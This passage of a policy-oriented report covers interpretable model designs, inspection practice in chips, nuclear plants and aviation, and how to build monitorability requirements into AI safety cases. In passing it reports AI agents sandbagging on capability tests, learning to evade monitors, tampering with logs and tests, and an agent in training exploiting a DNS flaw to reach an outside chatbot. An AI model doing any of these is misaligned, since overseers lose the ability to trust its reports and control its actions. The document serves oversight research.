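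These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to explain. The difficulty also depends on the kind of explanation required. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees. A method that is fast relative to the size of a tree would help little with language models, because a tree that reproduced one would be far too large to build.

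Under some further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also show that networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than networks with 36. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes later proofs that, for most non-trivial models, producing explanations that are both readable and faithful to the model's predictions is intractable. People ask all these questions about finished models, but the type of model the developer chose partly determines how hard they are to answer.

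### Concept bottlenecks and how they leak

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network does the difficult part of a task by converting an input into scores for concepts that people have named. A simple formula then computes the final decision from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020.

Suppose a spam filter has three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and blocks an email if the total is above 1:

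total = 2 × (asks for money) + 1 × (sounds urgent) − 3 × (known sender)

An email with concept scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.3, so the filter blocks it. A user who recognises the sender can change the third score to 1, which lowers the total to 1.8 + 0.8 − 3 = −0.4 and lets the email through. The user can be sure the correction will work because the filter's decision depends only on the concept scores.

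However, the concept scores may carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose many scam emails contain shortened links, which none of the three concepts covers. If the developer trains both parts together, the network can improve the filter by raising "asks for money" from 0.6 to 0.9 whenever an email contains such a link. This adds 0.6 to the total. The concept score still looks correct because both values are above 0.5, but a reader would think the email asked for money more clearly than it did.

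To reduce leakage, the developer can train the formula on people's yes-or-no labels and round the network's scores to 0 or 1. The filter would then ignore shortened links and catch less spam. According to Gao, Meng and colleagues, strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy in this way. Many later designs therefore add a side channel for information that the named concepts don't cover. This restores some accuracy, but the explanation then leaves out part of each decision.

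### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept bottleneck. Its team includes Julius Adebayo, who ran the 2018 test of heat maps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. The results below are Guide Labs' own.

To build a list of concepts, the team first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained a model to label text with these concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens. The concept module sits between the main network and the final step that scores each possible next token. The module adds up its parts, so each token's score can be split exactly into a contribution from each part. A score of 3.0 for "insulin" might consist of 1.8 from a concept for diabetes,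 0.7 from one for medication and 0.5 from unnamed parts.

Steerling-8B can also attribute an output to input tokens and to training data. Explaining an output by its inputs usually requires estimating what the model would do if a word were missing. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that learned to fill in masked words, so text with a missing word is a normal input for it. This avoids SHAP's problem with artificial inputs.

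Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. The module reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. As scale increased, the models' concepts became easier to separate and closer to human ones. The module accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the team projects that it would account for less than 1% of a frontier model's.

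If independent tests confirm this, it will be the best evidence so far that language models can be made readable with only modest trade-offs. But frontier models are much larger. By the usual rule of thumb, Steerling-8B took about 6.5 × 10²² operations to train, and a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would take about 1,900 times as many.

The exact division into concepts also explains only the last step. It shows that a concept for diabetes contributed to the word "insulin", but not how the main network beneath, which is still a transformer, determined that diabetes was relevant. An auditor looking for a hidden objective might need to know that. The developer also has to choose the named concepts before labelling the training data, and anything missing from the list ends up in the unnamed part.

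### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to make the whole network readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. If four weights are 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and 0.02, and the target is to keep one in four, only 0.9 survives. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it one of the largest. Training begins with all the weights and gradually reduces the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

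The models learned from Python code. To find out how they worked, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. They gave every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, an on-off switch.
2. When a switch was off, they froze the node at its average value over the training data.
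3. They trained the switches, but not the model, to do the task with as few nodes as possible.
4. They stopped at a fixed loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the quoted text has to end, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

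Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction of a mistake is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

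But the team spent about a day on each of the three circuits it studied closely, and always started from a known task. The main parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections, so the team thinks someone could find it without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283, and the team expects it would be difficult to trace without the task. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no task to start from.

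### The cost of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At that ratio, if a dense model costs $167 million to train, a weight-sparse model of similar ability would cost between $17 billion and $167 billion.

Much of this is a hardware problem. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits designed for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. Gao and colleagues believe better software would help, but that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised chips. They don't expect to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

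Widening a sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and easier to read. But the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. Even if they could, circuits for complex behaviour might be too large for a person to follow.

The team therefore also tried using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. They also ran mixed models, partly dense and partly sparse, and trained the sparse weights so that the mixed models gave the same predictions as the dense model.

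In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team suggests training a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and using the results in a safety case. This would be a post-hoc method, because nobody would have to rebuild the dense model.

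### Whether the circuits are real

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiment in 2026 with small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but several checks suggested that they didn't show how the original model worked.

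One check used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for an ordinary task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. There was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense rule, so the search had probably assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes. Some nodes also had a different role in a circuit than in the full model.

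Another check used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person. In the examples used for the search, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second person. The researcher ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when both people were the same sex. The full model gave the right answer 81% probability on average in those cases, so it could not have been using that shortcut.

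These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. The researcher also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average values, which made the circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits fail a stricter test, in which the nodes outside a circuit take values from other texts. The bracket circuit is better supported than most, because a failure predicted from it also occurred in the full model.

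Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem when they compared dense and sparse models trained on simple logic proofs. The models seemed to use many of the same attention heads. But some heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke these ties at random. When they compared connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models unless they agreed on a method beforehand.

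Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits altogether. They removed one weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, and they tested the rule on new text:

score = the lower of *recovery* and (1 − *inverse*)

Recovery is the share of lost performance that returns when the weight is restored only where the rule applies, and inverse is the share that returns when it is restored only where the rule doesn't apply. One weight in OpenAI's sparse model mattered only at the words "import" and "from". Restoring it at those words recovered all the lost performance, and restoring it elsewhere recovered none, so its rule scored close to 1.

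A weight counted as interpretable if its rule reliably scored at least 0.75 on several samples of new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed. The fairest comparison is between the replication's sparse and dense models, which have the same architecture and training text. In the sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one.

Sparse training therefore seems to make weights easier to understand, even if the published circuits are unreliable. But most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule, perhaps partly because the rules could describe only simple patterns in nearby tokens. The rules also show when a weight matters but not what it computes.

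### Built-in and post-hoc approaches compared

| | Built in | Post hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Exact for the part that the design makes readable | Varies by method and needs checking |
| Coverage | All of a rule list, the last step of Steerling-8B, simple tasks in weight-sparse models | Any model with saved weights, but usually one property or prompt at a time |
| Capability cost | None on some tabular data, a modest loss for Steerling-8B by its developer's account, 100 to 1,000 times the compute for weight-sparse models | None for the model itself, but some tools are expensive to run |
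| When to commit | Usually before training | After training, if the developer has kept the weights and data |

The advantage in faithfulness is clear only when people can read the whole model, as with a rule list. Weight-sparse models are built to be readable, but researchers still found their circuits by searching after training, so the explanations were open to the same doubts as other post-hoc explanations. A requirement that a model be "interpretable by design" would therefore be too vague unless it specified which part of the computation people can read and how they will check that the reading is correct.

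Post-hoc methods cover more of what today's models do, and they are the only option for models that already exist. But neither post-hoc methods nor models built to be read can yet rule out a hidden objective in a frontier model. A concept bottleneck, like a probe, can miss an objective that nobody has named.

The timing is also less rigid than it appears in the table. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe a method that modifies a pretrained language model and fine-tunes it to make its explanations more faithful. Developers can also add bridges after a dense model is finished. But Steerling-8B needed labelled text from the start of pretraining, so a developer who wanted the same design later would have to train the model again.

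Making frontier models fully readable by design currently sacrifices too much performance to justify requiring it. A milder requirement, similar to Rudin's reporting proposal, would be reasonable. Before a large training run, the developer could train small models with and without a readable component and publish the difference in performance. If Guide Labs is right about how much performance is lost, this comparison would show it while there was still time to change the design.

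Rudin's stronger rule already suits some parts of the systems around a language model. A program that decides whether to block an agent's action might use a probe's score, the type of file and the agent's permissions. These inputs are structured data with clear meanings, so a short list of rules may work as well as another neural network. The developer could require such a list even if the language model remained a black box.

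## How safety-critical engineering plans for inspection

Chips and nuclear plants, like AI models, are hard to open up once built, so engineers decide during design how people will inspect them. Regulators and safety engineers have begun to ask for something similar from machine learning developers, although trained networks differ from chips and pressure vessels in ways that limit how much of this approach applies.

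### Scan chains in computer chips

A chip stores its internal state in flip-flops, which hold one bit each. A tester can connect only to the chip's pins, and a large chip has far more flip-flops than pins. To get around this, designers add a switch to each flip-flop. In normal use, the flip-flop takes its next value from the surrounding logic. In test mode, it takes the value of the flip-flop before it, so that all of them form a queue, or scan chain, which a tester can fill and empty through a few pins. A test has three steps:

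1. The tester shifts in a chosen pattern, one bit per clock cycle.
2. The chip runs normally for one cycle, so that its logic acts on the pattern.
3. The tester shifts out the result and compares it with the values predicted from the design.

Suppose a circuit acts only when a 40-bit counter is full. A tester can use a scan chain to load the final value in 40 cycles. Otherwise, the tester might have to let the counter run through about 1.1 trillion values, which takes three hours at 100 million cycles per second.

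Scan chains make flip-flops larger, slow signals slightly and take time to use. If a chain has 100,000 flip-flops and the test needs 1,000 patterns, shifting them through takes about 100 million cycles, or two seconds at 50 million cycles per second. That is a long time on a production line, so designers split the flip-flops into many shorter chains and fill them in parallel. Scan chains are also a security risk. Attackers have used them to extract secret keys from encryption chips, and manufacturers often disable them after testing.

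Designers cannot add a scan chain to a finished chip. They would have to change the layout and manufacture a new batch, and in the meantime some defective chips would pass their tests and reach customers.

### Access for inspection in nuclear plants

The vessel and pipes that hold a reactor's coolant crack and corrode with age. *Inservice Inspection of Nuclear Power Plant Components*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), recounts that experts first expected to inspect these parts like equipment in fossil-fuel plants. This didn't work, and in 1970 ASME published separate rules, known as Section XI. The rules introduced the idea of designing a plant to permit inspection and repair, and required a complete examination before start-up to give later inspectors a baseline.

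Section 50.55a of the US federal regulations (eCFR) requires nuclear plants with construction permits from 1971 onwards to have the access that inspectors need to examine important components. Older plants only have to meet the inspection rules as far as is practical. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks access when a company applies to build or run a plant. Under the NRC's *Reactor Coolant Pressure Boundary Inservice Inspection and Testing* (2007), reviewers look for enough clearance around components, and for remote inspection equipment where radiation will keep people out. They also check that the operator will use the remote equipment for the baseline examination, to show that it works. The clearance and equipment take up space in the building, and the operator has to repeat the required examinations in every ten-year interval.

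The regulation treats access differently from inspection methods. When ASME revises Section XI, operators have to update their inspections, but this requirement excludes "design and access provisions" and applies only as far as the plant's existing design, geometry and materials allow. If an inspection is impractical, the NRC can excuse the operator and impose an alternative. Operators don't have to rebuild an old plant to meet a new access rule, so later inspectors depend heavily on the access the original designers provided.

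Separating access from inspection method helps answer the objection that people who write early requirements for AI can't foresee later methods. Section XI allows new inspection techniques once someone has validated them. An AI developer could likewise decide in advance what inspectors can reach, and leave open how they examine it.

A nuclear operator can already propose an alternative to parts of section 50.55a by showing that it is acceptably safe, or that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain in safety. The NRC must authorise the alternative before the operator uses it. In July 2026 the NRC proposed 17 changes to its licensing rules, according to Power Magazine. One would let companies request alternatives to more of section 50.55a, according to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*.

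### What poor access contributed to at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says that they found it by chance. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a hole that covered 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel liner, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the pressure.

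An NRC inspection team reported that staff could see and clean the lid only through 18 openings, each 5 by 7 inches, around its lower edge. Staff pushed a camera through on a pole, but the curve of the lid made the top hard to see, and in 1996 they examined only 50% to 60% of it. No other method was likely to find a small leak as early as visual inspection. A leak of 0.001 gallons a minute would be too small for the plant's detectors, but it would leave about 15 pounds of boric acid crystals in a year.

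Staff proposed better access to inspect the reactor lid in 1990. Managers cancelled the plan in 1992 because they considered the existing inspections adequate. An engineer proposed it again in 1994, and the plant approved it that year but didn't fund it until 1998. The plant scheduled the work for 2002, then postponed it to 2004. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* attributes the last delay to budget concerns and a plan to replace the lid in 2004 anyway. The company's investigators estimated that the crack began to leak between 1994 and 1996, so doing the work promptly after the 1994 approval might have exposed the leak near its start.

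The company's spokesperson told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that repairing the lid would cost $5 million to $10 million and a new one could cost $15 million to $20 million, including installation. Neither figure included the cost of keeping the plant shut. The NRC concluded that the plant's safety systems could have handled a failure of the liner.

Davis-Besse is mixed evidence for fixing access before construction. Every other plant of this design had improved access to its lid, so access could be improved after construction. Poor access was also only one of the problems. The company's *Root Cause Analysis Report* lists the inadequate programme that let boric acid stay on the lid as a root cause, and the postponed access openings as a contributing cause. From 1999, staff had also seen rust-coloured deposits elsewhere in the building but hadn't traced them to the lid.

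The case is more informative about what happens to requirements that are added late. Once the plant was running, the openings had to compete with other projects for money, and staff thought the problem that the openings would reveal was unlikely. A developer with a finished model could easily reason the same way about a second training run.

### The W-shaped process in aviation

Aircraft engineers often draw the development of a system as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right side runs back up through the matching tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, adapted this for neural networks by turning the V into a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

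1. Engineers set requirements for the system and its machine-learning component.
2. They collect, label and process data that meets those requirements.
3. They choose the metrics, the architectures to try and the way they will select a model.
4. They train models and select the best one.
5. They evaluate it on separate test data and study how it fails.
6. They adapt it to run on the aircraft's hardware.
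7. They check that the adapted model still performs as required.
8. They verify independently that the team used the right data correctly, and then that the whole system meets its requirements.

The middle peak of the W is the evaluation in step 5, when engineers check what the network has learned before they put it on an aircraft. An ordinary V has no such step because programmers write the software's behaviour themselves.

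Three of the eight steps come before training, so a developer following this process would have obvious places to put inspectability requirements. The rules on keeping data would belong in step 2, and a limit on hidden reasoning in step 3. These requirements would extend the process, which mostly checks whether a network performs as well in the air as it did in development. EASA treats explainability as a separate component in its plans for trustworthy AI. EASA and Daedalean considered how explanations could support both the checks on learning and the people who use the system.

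The report does not bind aircraft makers, but the work behind it has influenced the regulator. EASA drew on the first project with Daedalean when it drafted guidance on AI that assists people. It opened the guidance for consultation in April 2021.

### The York argument pattern

A requirement that a model be "explainable" is hard to check unless it specifies who needs the explanation and what for. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for this part of a safety case. Its main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support the claim, a developer has to show that:

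- the method gives the right kind of explanation and is faithful enough to the model;
- the format is one that its audience can understand;
- the right audience gets the explanation at the right time and in the right setting.

The right time to explain a prediction depends on how the model is used. A diagnostic tool may have to explain every prediction to a doctor, while a self-driving car may only need to give an explanation after an incident. Ward adds in *Interpretability requirements* that where an accident would be unacceptable, developers may prioritise a transparent model whose behaviour they can predict. He also says that interpretability should influence which model they select.

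Ward and Habli apply the template to a DeepMind system that detects eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. The method is this two-stage structure, which resembles how clinicians work, and the format is the map. The audience is the retinal clinicians, who see the map in the clinic alongside each diagnosis. If the map marks fluid where the scan shows none, a clinician has reason to distrust the result.

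Ward and Habli suggest that a system without the map would probably have been just as accurate. If so, the designers made the system somewhat easier to read with little loss of accuracy, but they had to choose the structure before they trained the networks.

The example also shows that such a structure can guarantee little. Ward and Habli call the method faithful by definition, because its explanation is the system's actual structure, but a clinician who sees the map knows only what the second network received, not how it got from there to a diagnosis. If a developer trained two such networks together, the map could also carry hidden information, as the scores in a concept bottleneck can.

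Under the template's timetable, developers write a first version of the argument while they prepare the data, then revise it during training, verification and deployment. Ward and Habli had not yet tested the template with practitioners when they published it.

### Guidance on choosing a model

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, advises organisations to consider how they will explain a model's results when they choose the model. If a system uses social or demographic data, they should prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes. The ICO accepts that black boxes are likely to work best for some tasks, such as recognising speech or classifying images. An organisation should use one only if it has considered the risks in advance and has additional tools that can explain the results well enough for the purpose. It should also record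 why it chose a black box and how each new version differs from the last.

According to the ICO, some banks and insurers train an opaque "challenger" model on the same data as an interpretable one, and use it to measure performance or find useful features. The interpretable model still makes the decisions that affect customers. Comparing the two models shows how much performance the interpretable design loses, as does training small language models with and without a readable component.

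The guidance is harder to apply to language models. The ICO classes all neural networks as black boxes, and it treats text from social media as social data when an organisation uses it to make decisions about people. A lender that used a language model to assess such text would therefore be using the kind of model that the ICO advises against. For most other uses, the advice amounts to finding good enough post-hoc tools, but the organisation may not know how good the tools are when it chooses the model.

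### What carries over to a trained network

A reviewer can measure the space around a pipe on a drawing, but can't use a drawing to check whether people will understand a neural network, because the network's weights don't exist until training. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, reports that the hazards of current AI applications are very difficult to analyse because the applications generally have no specification of how they should behave and their decisions are opaque.

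Inspection requires knowing what values to expect as well as being able to read them. Anyone who can run a network on their own computer can already read every number inside it, much as a chip tester reads a chip's internal state through a scan chain. But the tester also knows from the chip's design what the values should be, while nobody can work out from a network's architecture what its activations should be when it is reasoning honestly.

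Unlike corrosion, a model can also learn to evade a monitor it is trained against. An inspection method that worked on an early checkpoint may therefore fail on the finished model.

Some requirements carry over better than others:

| Requirement | Example in a nuclear plant | Example for a model | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Clearance around a weld | A limit on NLS depth | Before training, from the design and training plan |
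| Records | The baseline examination | Saved checkpoints, data and logs | The plan before training, the records as they accumulate |
| Access | Openings and remote cameras | Permission and software to run the model and extract its activations | Before training, with a trial on an early checkpoint |
| Readability | Images clear enough to show a crack | Reasoning from which a monitor can detect sabotage | Only on a trained model, and again after further training |

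Requirements on structure carry over to a model because they concern the path that information takes, which the developer chooses. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the information.

Record-keeping carries over to AI development almost unchanged. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the programme for controlling boric acid did not require staff to keep their inspection checklists. When investigators asked for the completed checklists from 2000, nobody could produce them, so the investigators could not judge how well staff had reviewed the leaks. An AI developer can check that it is saving the right files without knowing how to interpret them.

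Access requirements also apply to AI models, and the nuclear practice of using the planned equipment for the baseline examination is worth copying. A developer could let inspectors run the probes and monitors planned for the final model on an early checkpoint. If the software can't extract activations, or the inspectors lack permission to run the model, they will find out while the problem is still easy to fix.

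Readability is the exception because a developer can't promise before training that the model will pass a readability test. The developer can still choose the test, the passing score and the checkpoints at which to apply it in advance, but the requirement also has to include what the developer will do if the model fails.

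## How to write an inspectability requirement into a safety case

If a developer decides in advance what to do when a model fails a readability test, that plan belongs in a document that people consult before they continue training or release the model. A safety case suits this purpose because developers prepare one before taking those steps. But the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier models mostly assume inspectability rather than require it.

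### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- objectives, which state what "safe enough" means for this system;
- arguments, which are claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives;
- evidence that the claims are true, such as test results;
- scope, which describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds.

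The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Someone else then reviews the case before it goes to the decision-makers.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much it could improve with better prompts and software. The scope covers the architecture, the training and an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. It also allows for a year of improvements and some further training, after which the developer has to write a new case.

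The argument in this illustrative sketch depends on inspection in two unstated ways. First, the capability tests record what the model did, but the argument is about what it could do. A model that deliberately underperformed would produce the same results as one that lacked the capability, so the argument holds only if someone would have noticed the underperformance. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably notice covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra. Second, the sketch lists the AI assistant as a fact about the deployment, but the assistant is useful only if misuse is visible in the activity it monitors.

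A developer can make such an assumption explicit by adding it as a claim: "If the model had underperformed on purpose, our examiners would have found out." The claim needs evidence like any other, and an inspectability requirement specifies what that evidence must be. The requirement supports the objective but can't replace it, because a model can be easy to inspect and still be dangerous.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

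Most work on frontier safety cases concerns the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

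The documentation should cover alignment training, the sandboxes that contain the model, and monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports several rules that bear on inspection:

- OpenAI should store the transcripts of agents in RL, testing and internal use so that nobody can alter them.
- Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.
- A colleague should write a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team should answer it.
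- The reviewers should include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them should be able to veto the run.
- Auditors should have enough access to check the case.
- If a new problem undermines the case, a plan should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. A developer with these records could look for traits that passed from one model to the next.

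OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice. The guidelines give reviewers real power, but they apply only from RL onward, when the architecture and pretraining are already fixed. The reported rules don't include a passing score for monitorability, so each reviewer has to decide how much is enough.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company's precautions change as a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI assesses monitorability during training and before release, and it may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

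The same report describes an incident that shows a gap in the rule on alerts. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A rule that pauses training only after an unanswered alert would probably not have helped, because someone had responded promptly.

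### The York critique

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier safety cases from the perspective of older safety-critical industries, where engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues object that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the term but mostly use it for arguments that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step in the argument.

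They want managers to consider the risks of a new architecture before anyone develops it, for example when a design performs better but obscures the chain of thought. This is a judgement about good engineering practice, and there is little data to test it against. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any empirical evidence shows that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do. They also mention that some industries write a safety case before building the system, and that a developer could use one to decide whether to start a training run, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

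Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into hard standards, because a case is supposed to change with the system. A developer can set a fixed threshold for inspectability without creating such a standard by choosing it for one system and one use, justifying it in the argument, and revising it under agreed rules. Feakins and colleagues object as well to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as pretraining, since decisions at one stage affect the others. A developer can avoid this problem by following one requirement through every stage.

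### The fields of a usable requirement

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards shared by all developers. Developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*) before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would focus on monitorability, but OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence that would pass the check, as ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a first draft, but no model can fail the check until someone specifies the threshold and the evidence required.

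A testable requirement has seven fields. The table contrasts a vague requirement with a testable one for an agent that writes code.

| Field | Vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the agent monitorable? | Did the agent tamper with logs, tests or security settings during this task? |
| Who answers | The safety team | A named monitoring model, plus a reviewer who did not help train the agent |
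| Access | Appropriate access | The full transcript, the written reasoning and the changed files, but no hint of which runs contain tampering |
| Measure | Monitor performance | The share of planted tampering that they catch, and the share of ordinary runs that they wrongly flag |
| Threshold | High | At least 95% caught and at most 1% wrongly flagged, each with 95% confidence |
| Date | Before release | Four weeks before the planned release, on the exact weights planned for release |
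| On failure | Appropriate action | No release, and a new test with new cases after any repair |

The developer should take the question from the safety argument, by identifying which claim would fail if nobody could answer the question. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves some risks unaddressed. A question that is too narrow also leaves out risks. In the Hugging Face incident, asking about each agent separately would have missed the message board they shared.

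The measure has to include false alarms as well as correct detections. The test date should leave time to act on a bad result, because a test finished the night before a public launch puts great pressure on whoever has to report a failure.

The failure field should include the name of the person who can stop the work and the time they have to decide. OpenAI has built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but in the September incident the delay came before anyone gave the instruction.

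### One requirement through four checks

Suppose a developer plans to use the coding agent on its own systems and claims in the safety case that staff would discover any tampering before the altered code ran. Before the agent exists, the developer can check whether the final test of the agent has a reasonable chance of success. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Check | What the developer examines | Condition for continuing | Response to failure |
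|---|---|---|---|
| Before fixing the architecture | NLS depth, the form of memories and messages, and the plan for keeping records | Depth no more than twice that of a named public model, memories and messages stored as text, and money set aside for storage | Change the design |
| After a small pilot model | Monitoring software, graders, and reasoning without a chain of thought | The software works, no grader sees the reasoning, and the pilot reasons silently no better than a conventional model of the same size | Change the design or the training code, then train another pilot |
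| At every tenth of the RL run | Detection of planted tampering, and CoT controllability | No more than 10 of 100 cases missed, and controllability below 20% | Pause, and return to the last checkpoint that passed |
| Before release | Detection on new cases, and false alarms on ordinary work | No more than 2 of 124 cases missed, and no more than 4 of 1,000 ordinary runs flagged | Don't release |

The architecture check uses structural limits because there is no behaviour to measure yet. It takes little work, and a failure means redrawing a plan. The check is meant to exclude designs that could reason at length where no monitor can read the reasoning. It can't guarantee good monitoring, as GPT-6 Astra suggests.

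The pilot is the last chance to change the architecture without losing the main training run. If the main run costs $167 million, a pilot with 1% of the compute costs about $1.7 million, and adding a conventional pilot for comparison would double that. OpenAI set a partial precedent in August 2026 by keeping its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*).

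A failure at this stage is more informative than a pass. If the monitoring software can't read the pilot model's records, it won't be able to read the main model's either. But a small model may write openly only because it lacks the skill to do anything else, so a pass doesn't show that the main model will be easy to monitor.

During RL, the developer starts to measure detection directly and repeats the test throughout the run, because a single test at the end could miss a temporary drop. The limit of 10 misses in 100 is deliberately looser than the release limit. If the true detection rate is still 95%, a single check will stop the run by chance only about 1% of the time. If the rate has dropped to 85%, the check will stop the run about 90% of the time. The developer must also keep the results out of the reward.

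The release test measures almost exactly the property claimed in the safety case, so it should count for more than any earlier proxy. If a model's tampering goes unnoticed, a low NLS depth does not make up for it.

### How many tests it takes

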